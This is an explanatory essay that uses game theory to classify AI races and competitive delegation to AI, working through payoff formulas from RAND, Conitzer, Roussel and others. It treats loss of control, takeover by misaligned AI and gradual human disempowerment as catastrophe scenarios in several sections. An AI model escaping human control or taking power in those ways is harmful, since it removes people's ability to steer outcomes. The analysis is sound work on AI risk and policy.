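# Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or Chicken: Which Game Describes AI Races and Competitive Delegation to AI

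## The choice to race or hold back as a two-player game

An AI race is a rivalry in which companies or governments develop AI faster, or rely on it more heavily, than they would if they had no competitors. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several models of such a rivalry. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The stag hunt, chicken and deadlock are less familiar and lead to different advice. For example, a company that is certain its competitor will stop still gains by racing in a prisoner's dilemma, but does better to stop too in a stag hunt.

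Most public discussion describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) listed 1,324 signatures. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure keeps any lab from slowing down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher rejects the label and argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or stop the AI systems they built, is likely enough or bad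 enough.

### Building faster and handing over decisions

Companies and governments choose how fast to build more capable AI and how many decisions to hand over to it. For both choices, *racing* means pressing ahead and *restraint* means holding back.

Authors define restraint differently. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them always ends up with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Restraint in this model therefore means building the technology more carefully. In the philosophy teacher's essay, restraint means not building superintelligent AI at all, and if both sides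 choose it, nothing happens. A government might accept a slower pace but refuse a halt, so anyone who names the game has to say which kind of restraint the players can choose.

Handing decisions to AI is already routine in software. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI models now produce most of the code at the big AI developers, though four years earlier they could hardly program at all. Axios reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80 percent of the company's code. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation to go the same way, because AI will eventually make them faster and better than people do. A delegation competition is a rivalry in which each party hands over more decisions because the others do. In such a competition,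 a firm races by letting AI act without close checks, and holds back by keeping people in charge and accepting that it will be slower.

### Four payoffs

Two players with two choices each can produce four outcomes, and each player attaches a payoff to every one of them. Game theorists label the payoffs with letters:

- T ("temptation") is a player's payoff from racing alone while the rival holds back.
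- R ("reward") is the payoff from mutual restraint.
- P ("punishment") is the payoff from mutual racing.
- S ("sucker") is the payoff from holding back alone while the rival races.

In an Econlib article, the economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff use Coca-Cola and Pepsi as an example. If both companies charge a high price, each earns 10 million dollars a month. If only one cuts its price, it earns 12 million and the other earns 7 million. If both cut, each earns 9 million. Cutting the price corresponds to racing, so T is 12, R is 10, P is 9 and S is 7.

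If Coca-Cola keeps its price high, Pepsi earns 12 million by cutting its price and 10 million by not cutting. If Coca-Cola cuts, Pepsi earns 9 million by cutting and 7 million by not cutting. Cutting is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a player whatever the other does. It is dominant for Coca-Cola too, so both cut and each earns 9 million, though each would have earned 10 million if both had kept their prices high. The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, because a company that raised its price by itself would fall from 9 million to 7 million. High prices on both sides are not an equilibrium, because either company can go from 10 million to 12 million by cutting alone.

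A payoff covers whatever the player cares about, which need not be money or even self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that people who rationally pursue any goals can end up achieving less of them than if they had not pursued them rationally. An AI company whose leaders fear an accident, and who trust themselves with powerful AI more than they trust a rival, may put a high value on T for unselfish reasons. The payoffs cover only the players. Cola drinkers are better off when the two companies fail to keep prices high, and an AI race likewise affects people who don't get to choose whether to race.

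### The comparisons that decide which game it is

Pepsi only had to compare T with R, to see whether it would gain by racing if the rival held back, and P with S, to see whether it would lose by holding back if the rival raced. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the case T > R "greed" and the case P > S "fear". Both terms refer to differences between payoffs, not to emotions, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* explains.

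A little algebra shows why the two comparisons matter so much. Suppose a player believes that the rival will hold back with probability p. Racing then has an expected payoff of pT + (1 − p)P, and restraint has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S. Subtracting one from the other:

gain from racing = p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)

For Pepsi both differences are 2 million dollars, so cutting the price gains 2 million whatever p is. Racing is dominant whenever both differences are positive, since it is the better choice whatever the rival does, and restraint is dominant when both are negative. When one is positive and the other negative, the better choice depends on p and on the sizes of the two differences.

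Whether mutual racing is a bad result for the players themselves depends on a third comparison, between R and P. Each cola company loses a million dollars a month because both cut their prices, so R > P and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If P were higher than R, cutting would still be dominant, but both companies would be better off than if neither had cut, and the game would be deadlock.

These three comparisons classify every case except ties, assuming a player is always better off when its rival holds back (T > P and R > S). With both greed and fear, T is the highest payoff and S the lowest, so only the order of R and P remains open. With fear but no greed, the order is R > T > P > S, which is a stag hunt. With greed but no fear, it is T > R > S > P, which is chicken. With neither, restraint is dominant and the game is harmony. The assumption is plausible for most rivals but can fail.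 A government that would rather see its rival build powerful AI than see nobody build it ranks S above R, and its payoffs may fit none of the five games.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example: T, R, P, S | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4, 3, 1, 0 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 4, 1, 3, 0 | Race | Race | Both race |
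| Stag hunt | R > T, P > S and R > P | 3, 4, 1, 0 | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4, 3, 0, 1 | Race | Hold back | One races and the other holds back |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | 3, 4, 0, 1 | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

The example numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken come from Leibo and colleagues, and the rows for deadlock and harmony rearrange the same four numbers. Swapping T and R in the prisoner's dilemma gives the stag hunt, and swapping P and S gives chicken, so small changes in the payoffs a player expects can change the game.

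Three of the names come from stories. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor offers each of two suspects, held in separate cells, a lighter sentence for confessing. Both confess, although each would be better off if both stayed silent. In the stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each hunts the stag only if sure the other will too. In chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. The stag hunt is also called an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

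According to Axios, a slowdown by everyone at once might make AI safer, while a lab or country that slowed by itself would risk defeat. In the table's terms, the first claim is R > P and the second is P > S. This description fits a stag hunt as well as the prisoner's dilemma named in the headline, because it doesn't address whether a lab would gain by racing past competitors who had really stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes as an opponent, made the fuller case in 2024. He called arms control unstable because of both the incentive to race ahead (T > R) and the fear that others will act on that incentive (P > S). Together these inequalities make racing dominant, but it takes evidence to show whether they hold for real developers and governments.

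### Honest advisors and gradual disempowerment

An *honest advisor* is a human or AI that tells its principal (the person or organization it works for) the truth about payoffs, risks and rivals and recommends what serves that principal best. It has no duty to the other player. Honest advisors to Pepsi and Coca-Cola would each recommend the price cut, and if both companies followed this good advice, each would earn 9 million dollars instead of 10 million.

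Truthful advice can still change what a player does. It may correct the player's view of its own payoffs, for instance by showing that loss of control is more likely than the player thought, and the corrected payoffs may describe a different game. It may also correct the player's view of the rival, but that helps only if the player's best choice depends on what the rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma it does not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

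Much AI safety work aims to build systems that do what their designers and users want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to preserve people's influence. They say economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human labor and thought. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US national output for over a century, and a government that lives on taxes from workers has reason to keep them educated and content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. Competition drives the change, because companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to those that do not, and countries that rely on humans for defense or regulation lose ground to countries that give AI more power. People could lose their influence even while each AI system faithfully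 follows its user's goals. The textbook chapter *Game Theory* describes a similar end point for a corporate race to deploy AI, an economy in which AIs make all the important decisions and which humans can no longer steer.

One objection is that people would notice the loss of human influence and coordinate to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure in one area spills over into others, since companies that profit from automation will spend some of the profit on influencing law and public opinion. This forecast is based on incentives and remains contested. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms behind it and a related scenario. The argument makes a good case for fear (P > S) and a fair one for greed (T > R), but a weaker one for R > P, at least for firms. The whole public would bear the loss of human influence, and a firm's owners might be quite happy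 with a world in which every firm delegates. For them the game could be deadlock, even if most other people would prefer that every firm hold back.

### What two players and a single move leave out

Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries that move once, simultaneously and with the same information, and acknowledge that this does not capture the full complexity of the present race. Real races have more players. If an agreement needs five labs to hold back, and each does so independently with a probability of one half, all five hold back one time in 32. Players also differ. One side may have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the other those of a stag hunt. The second side, knowing that its rival will race, then races too, so greed on one side is enough to cause mutual racing. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier experiments that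 people cooperate less when their payoffs are unequal.

Repeating the game can encourage restraint. A cola company that cheats for one month gains $2 million, and each following month of mutual price-cutting costs it $1 million. By Dixit and Nalebuff's arithmetic, two months of retaliation cancel the gain, and longer retaliation deters cheating. This works only if the rival can detect the cheating and the cheater cares about later months. An AI race that one side can win outright may have no later rounds in which to retaliate.

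Real choices also vary in degree and unfold over time, and each side sees part of what the other does. Leibo and colleagues tested how much this matters by training AI agents in two simulated worlds, one where they gathered apples and could knock each other out of the game, and one where they hunted prey as a pack. Reduced to four payoffs, both worlds were prisoner's dilemmas. Yet a change that encouraged cooperation among the gatherers discouraged it among the hunters, so two rivalries classified as the same game may still need different remedies.

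## How the prize, the loss and the risk decide which game it is

The payoffs T, R, P and S of an AI race follow from estimates of how much winning is worth, how bad losing would be, and how bad and how likely a catastrophe would be. Several papers turn these estimates into formulas that show the level of risk at which one game becomes another. Which game it is also depends heavily on how much danger a second racer adds to the danger from the first. Some models fix this added danger by assumption, which rules out certain games.

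### The threshold between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

In the model of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, two players each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. A player that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gets W. A player that loses to such a winner gets L, a negative number. With probability q the winner loses control of its AI, and then both players get D, the payoff from catastrophe, which is also negative. If both build, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0, so W, L and D measure how much better or worse each outcome is than a world without superintelligence. The four payoffs are:

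- T = (1 − q)W + qD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD
- S = (1 − q)L + qD

Greed, the gain from racing against a rival that holds back, requires T > R, which here means T > 0. With |D| for the size of the catastrophe, that is the case when (1 − q)W is larger than q|D|. Solving for q gives the risk at which greed disappears:

q* = W / (W + |D|)

q* is 50 percent if catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

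Fear, the loss from holding back while the rival races, does not disappear in the same way. It equals P − S = (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. A player whose rival is racing faces the same risk q whether or not it joins in, and joining gives it an even chance of winning. The essay assumes that the loser loses exactly what the winner gains, so L = −W. The chances of winning and losing then cancel out, leaving P = qD, and mutual racing (P) is always worse than mutual restraint (R). The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when q is below q* and a stag hunt when q is above it.

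The threshold q* does not depend on L, the loss from defeat, because it comes from comparing T with R, and a player does not lose to its rival in either case. A worse defeat does increase fear, so in a stag hunt a player must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

The essay answers Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who argued that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build the weapons without firing them, while building superintelligent AI and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. By the formula, 50 percent is the right threshold only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. The essay also shows that building a weapon and firing it can be different games. Suppose that building nuclear weapons costs 1 and that a country with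 a monopoly can take 2 from its rival. Then T is 1, R is 0, P is −1 and S is −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Firing the weapons is a stag hunt if both sides can retaliate. A lone attacker suffers retaliation and gets −2, mutual restraint gives 0, mutual attack gives −4, and the victim of a first strike gets −5. An AI race above q* is also a stag hunt, since the side that races alone expects to hurt itself.

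The weak point of the argument is the ratio of D to W, which nobody can measure. One reader commented under the essay that victory could outweigh doom for someone who hopes to shape the whole future, or for a leader who might live indefinitely instead of dying of old age if progress is fast. If W were twice |D|, the threshold q* would be 67 percent. Two governments can agree that the risk is 10 percent and still face different games. If one considers catastrophe 4 times as bad as victory is good, its threshold is 20 percent and it faces a prisoner's dilemma. If the other considers catastrophe 20 times as bad, its threshold is just under 5 percent and it faces a stag hunt.

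### Four cases with numbers

With W = 1 and D = −9, changing only the loss and the risk produces four different games. The chicken row drops the essay's assumption that the risk is the same with one racer as with two.

| L | Risk, one racer | Risk, two racers | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| −1 | 20% | 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |
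| −0.5 | 2% | 2% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.065 | −0.67 | Deadlock |
| −1 | 5% | 30% | 0.5 | 0 | −2.7 | −1.4 | Chicken |

At a risk of 5 percent, a lone racer has a 95 percent chance of 1 and a 5 percent chance of −9, for an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. It therefore gains by racing even if it knows its rival has stopped. At 20 percent, the expected payoff is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so a player that trusts its rival to stop will stop too. A player that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing then yields −1.8 and stopping yields −2.6.

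Deadlock appears when losing is less bad than winning is good. With L = −0.5, an even chance of winning or losing is worth 0.25 before counting the risk, and at a risk of 2 percent mutual racing is still worth 0.065, slightly more than mutual restraint. These players would not want a treaty even if compliance were guaranteed. As the risk grows, the game is a deadlock up to about 2.7 percent, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10 percent, and a stag hunt above that. Someone who argues that the danger is small and second place is tolerable is therefore describing a deadlock, although public debate usually treats mutual racing as bad for everyone.

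In the chicken case, a lone racer faces a 5 percent risk and two racers face 30 percent. Each side would like to race alone. But if its rival is already racing, joining in gives it a payoff of −2.7 and yielding gives −1.4, so it does better to yield.

### RAND's model: a prize that somebody always wins

In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, where one of the two countries always ends up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first to arrive receives A and the other receives B, a smaller but still positive amount. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Any acceleration, by either country, imposes a cost c on both. This cost stands for loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. The payoffs are:

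- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = (A + B)/2
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

The condition for greed, T > R, simplifies to (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is the extra chance of coming first that a country gains by accelerating alone, multiplied by the difference in payoff between first and second place. If it exceeds the shared cost, c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it does not, Abraham and colleagues call the result a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt.

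Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, and first place is worth 8 more than second, so accelerating alone gains it 2 before the shared cost, c. If c is 1, T is 7, R is 6, P is 5 and S is 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, T is 5, R is 6, P is 3 and S is 1, which is a stag hunt. Deadlock cannot occur, because mutual acceleration leaves each country's chance of being first at one half and lowers both payoffs by c.

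The condition depends heavily on x. If cutting corners barely improved a country's chances of winning, x would be close to one half, and even a small shared cost would be enough for a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues mention that small accidents during rushed development could reduce the advantage of cutting corners by causing a public backlash that slows the country down.

Second place also matters here, unlike in the essay. When both countries are careful, one of them still comes second, so a lower B makes speeding up more tempting. When restraint means that nobody builds, neither country comes second as long as both stop. How bad it is to lose therefore affects the temptation to break a slowdown but not a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

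### How much risk a second racer adds

Neither model can produce a game of chicken. In chicken, a player prefers yielding to racing when its rival races (S > P), and yielding is only worth it if it reduces the risk. In the essay, the first superintelligence defeats any later one or prevents it from arising, so only the winner's AI matters and a second racer adds no danger. In RAND's model, one accelerating country imposes the whole cost c. In both, a player that holds back while its rival races lowers its own chance of winning, to zero in the essay and to x in RAND's model, without reducing the risk.

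Abraham and colleagues list conditions for chicken in an appendix and call them unrealistic. The cautious country would have to be the likelier winner (x > 0.5), and either second place would have to be worth more than first (B > A) or c would have to be negative. But under their own payoffs, x > 0.5 and B > A don't produce chicken, because (0.5 − x)(A − B) is then positive and racing is still the best response to racing. Opposite choices can be an equilibrium only if c is negative, which would mean that reckless development benefits everyone. The report acknowledges that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

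Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, works out two extremes of a game in which each player chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which then does the same. Starting is worth 1 to the player that does it and nothing to the other, and does expected damage r to both. If the damage from two processes adds up, a player gets 1 − r for starting alone (T), 0 if neither starts (R), 1 − 2r if both start (P) and −r if only the other starts (S). Starting therefore changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the other player does. At r = 1/4 both players start and both prefer that to nobody starting, which is deadlock. At r = 3/4 both still start but would prefer that nobody did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2 starting lowers a player's payoff whatever the other does, and the game is harmony.

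At the other extreme, self-improvement is either disastrous no matter who starts it or safe for everybody. A second process then adds no danger, so P equals T, and at r = 3/2 the game is a stag hunt. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and live in a duplex that may have been built from extremely flammable materials. A tenant living there alone would never light a candle, but if the neighbor's candles are already burning, lighting more doesn't change whether the house burns down, so the tenant might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles, and suggests that people might drift into it, for example if candles used to be tiny, everybody got used to lighting them, and then only large ones were for sale.

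Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the extremes. The same formulas cover the middle, and also the case in which two processes do more than twice the damage of one:

| Damage from two processes, compared with one | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | r below 1 | – | r above 1 | – | – |
| 1.5 times | r below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | – | r above 2 |
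| 2 times | r below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | – | – | r above 1 |
| 3 times | r below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.5 | – | 0.5 to 1 | r above 1 |

A stag hunt requires the second racer to add less danger than the first, and chicken requires it to add more. In the essay's model, the same rule for chicken follows when L = −W. A lone racer gains only if (1 − q)W exceeds the expected damage it causes, and a second racer loses only if the expected damage it adds exceeds (1 − q)W. Chicken therefore requires two racers to create more than twice the risk of one. In the example where one racer creates a 5 percent risk, chicken begins when the risk for two passes 15.6 percent. If each racer's AI carried its own independent 5 percent risk, the total would be 9.75 percent and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

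If all developers use similar methods, those methods probably work for all of them or fail for all of them, so a second racer adds little risk. That favors the stag hunt. If each project can go wrong in its own way, the risks nearly add up, and once they are high enough, holding back is best whatever the rival does. The essay's author makes a similar point in reply to a comment: if a loser's AI could also cause doom, harmony would take over at the top of the risk scale. If the rivalry itself is the main source of danger, two racers could more than double the risk, because a developer without competitors has time for checks that a developer in a close race would skip. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival in fear of military defeat might attack data centers and chip factories before the AI is finished. But war can also follow when only one side races, so this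 danger makes racing alone worse as well as racing together.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the danger depend on how far the more advanced of two firms has moved ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as research and institutions improve. As in the essay, a firm that catches up with its rival adds no danger of its own. But the firms choose their speed continuously and respond to each other. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and at high risk only pacing is. The essay's model has no range of risk where only pacing is an equilibrium, short of certain doom. This difference arises because the firm that is ahead in Fudenberg and Koh's model sets the danger by itself and can reduce it by pausing, without the other firm's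 agreement.

### Checking two matrices that argue against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* and a later article on AGI both conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Each includes payoff tables, at least one of which does not support that conclusion.

Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 if both cooperate (R) and 1 if both defect (P). The cell in the "cooperate" row and "defect" column contains the pair 2, 0. By the usual convention the row player's payoff comes first, so the state that cooperates alone gets 2 (S) and the state that defects alone gets 0 (T). Cooperation is then best whatever the other state does, and the game is harmony. If the column player's payoff comes first, T is 2 and S is 0, and the matrix is a stag hunt. The numbers are probably in the wrong order, because the text clearly describes a stag hunt, with two equilibria and each state ready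 to defect if the other does.

Their case rests on a premise they take from advocates of racing, that states mainly seek to survive. On this view, the United States would race to keep China from gaining a decisive advantage, not to dominate the world. In the essay's model, such a state gains nothing by beating a rival that has already stopped, so W and q* are both 0 and any risk at all makes the game a stag hunt. This result holds only for a state with purely defensive aims. A government that also wants faster economic growth, cures for diseases or military superiority has a positive W, so the game it faces again depends on the size of the risk.

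Even a purely defensive state may race. In one of their examples, the United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States does not. If Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control, building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and abstaining carries a 20 percent chance. The United States therefore builds, although it would prefer that nobody did.

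Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the matrix that they attribute to advocates of racing and change one payoff after each stage of their argument:

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of racing's advocates | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than they admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
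| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Between prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt |
| Cooperation and deterrence can work | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The article says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the third stage, but this is true only of strict dominance. A player whose rival holds back gets 3 either way, and a player whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so it is still weakly dominant. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but any doubt that the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice. The tie is not just a detail of the numbers, because readers of the article are meant to rely on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

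The final matrix is a stag hunt, with 5 > 3 > 1 > 0, because R rises from 3 to 5. The increase reflects the benefits that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect from cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. The conclusion therefore depends on states finding a form of cooperation that leaves them better off than racing alone. Otherwise, R remains tied with T at 3.

The article's earlier arguments could have supported its conclusion more directly. It lists five kinds of catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a gradual breakdown of social systems, and a slow transfer of power to AI. It uses them to lower P, the payoff from mutual racing, but most of them can also happen when one country races alone, so they should lower T, the payoff from racing alone, too. If they brought T from 4 to below 3, the game would be a stag hunt without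 any increase in R, the payoff from mutual restraint. The stag hunt arises this way in the essay's model, where the risk to a lone racer removes the temptation to race.

### The dispute over a decisive advantage

The size of W depends mostly on whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, calls the first mover's advantage almost unlimited for the winner and fatal for the loser. It argues that Washington and Beijing are stuck in a "suicide region", in which both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more.

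That fear is a claim about L. It explains why each side would race if it expected the other to, but that is equally true in a stag hunt. To show that a state would also break a mutual halt, one has to argue that winning is worth the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a prize for the winner. If the AI is aligned, the first to deploy AGI receives its value, minus the follower's share of the market. If it is not, the winner suffers the harm of a global catastrophe. The winner pays for the investment in either case. The paper predicts that the follower's share will be close to zero. If the investment is also negligible, the winner's payoff matches the essay's formula for T, and a catastrophe 9 times as large as the prize again gives a threshold of 10 percent. If the follower kept half of the market, the threshold would fall to 5.3 percent.

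Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would bring dominance. Perhaps no single step in capability is decisive, so the winner might have to be many steps ahead, and such a lead is hard to build and keep. Catching up may be cheaper than pushing the frontier forward. Rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, or steal it outright, since AI companies cannot yet keep out the best-resourced state hackers. Military strength also depends on manufacturing large numbers of weapons. And a state that expects to lose may use sabotage or missiles. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), another RAND publication, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, even though cooperation would bring the highest growth.

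The best reply to these doubts is that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one before rivals had time to copy anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treated this as an open possibility in 2025. In November 2026, Conitzer reported that AI companies were starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, though what it would produce remained unclear.

Doubts about dominance can favor restraint or weaken the case for it. If the prize shrinks from 1 to 0.2 while D stays at −9, q* falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent, and a stag hunt becomes much more likely. But the same doubts make losing less bad, and a mild loss combined with a low risk gives deadlock. A skeptic who thinks that AI is an ordinary technology, neither decisive nor very dangerous, has little reason to want a treaty.

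Fortune (2026) bases its case for the stag hunt on AI's benefits rather than its dangers. One country's use of AI leaves no less of it for others, so countries that cooperate on research, rules and trade may all gain more than they would alone. In the game's terms, the claim is that R exceeds T. The argument holds only if restraint means developing AI together, because if it means that nobody builds AI, benefits that spread easily give everyone a reason to build it.

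Katzke and Futerman's argument is harder for advocates of racing to reject, because it starts from their own premise that AI could give one state a decisive advantage. For that to happen, AI capabilities would have to grow too quickly for rivals to keep up. Methods for controlling the AI would then have to keep pace with the same growth, in very little time, and an AI able to defeat the strongest armies would be the worst one to lose control of. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good even for selfish players, since the prize itself may be dangerous.

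In the formula, a bigger prize raises the threshold q*, but the risk also rises if the bigger prize is more dangerous. If the prize doubled from 1 to 2 and D stayed at −9, q* would rise from 10 to 18 percent. A state that had put the risk at 8 percent would have faced a prisoner's dilemma before the change. It would still face one if the faster growth raised its estimate to 15 percent, but it would be in a stag hunt if the estimate rose to 25 percent. If the catastrophe also became twice as bad, q* would stay at 10 percent, and either estimate would make the game a stag hunt.

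## How a lead, time and secrecy change the game

Rivals face a single fixed game if they are equal, choose once and have full knowledge of each other. Real rivals are seldom equal, can change course, and hide part of what they do, so the same two companies or governments can move from one game to another even when the prize and the danger stay the same.

### The laggard's temptation

The argument about leads goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which models several teams trading safety for speed. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. The "enmity", a number between 0 and 1, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, and at 1 the two are equally bad. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, the highest score wins, and the chance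 of disaster is the share of precautions that the winner skipped. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can take precautions equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it took more, the second-place team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent for a lead of 0.1 and 50 percent for a lead of 0.5.

Roussel and colleagues apply the idea to two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and allow a catastrophe to be worse than defeat. Their model has four variables:

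- the capability gap, which is the frontrunner's lead
- the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, which measures how much worse a safe defeat is than a safe victory
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes the lead a less reliable guide to who wins

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the winning state raced and none if it paused. The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale. Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but in their formulas one of the states still wins when both pause, so it is closer to the careful pace in RAND's model than to a halt.

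Racing helps a state as much as an extra 0.15 of lead would. The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good. Only the lead changes from row to row.

| Lead | Frontrunner: T, R, P, S | Frontrunner's game | Laggard: T, R, P, S | Laggard's game | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.13, −0.06 | Stag hunt | 0.45, 0.50, 0.13, −0.06 | Stag hunt | Both pause, or both race ("Trust") |
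| 0.1 | 0.51, 0.73, 0.32, 0.19 | Stag hunt | 0.34, 0.27, −0.07, −0.20 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race ("Preemption") |
| 0.2 | 0.53, 0.88, 0.45, 0.51 | Harmony | 0.21, 0.12, −0.20, −0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") |

With no lead, two states that trust each other can both pause. At a lead of 0.1, racing while the frontrunner pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent, which is worth the risk. The frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but it can infer that the laggard will race, so it races too. At a lead of 0.2, racing still raises the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 percent, but the frontrunner keeps a 62 percent chance of winning even if it pauses alone, and pausing avoids the risk from its own AI. An honest advisor would therefore tell the frontrunner to pause and the laggard to race.

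In the remaining world, Safe Harmony, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. Equal rivals reach it only if catastrophe is almost 9 times as bad as victory is good, but with a lead of 0.2 a ratio of 3.6 is enough. A lead therefore helps when both sides greatly fear catastrophe and does harm when they fear it moderately. Roussel and colleagues describe Preemption, in which mutual racing is the only stable outcome, as the typical result near parity. By their formulas, it persists up to the highest ratio at a lead of about 0.13, where the laggard can just overtake by racing. Avoiding it there takes a ratio of at least 3.1, compared with 1.6 for equal rivals.

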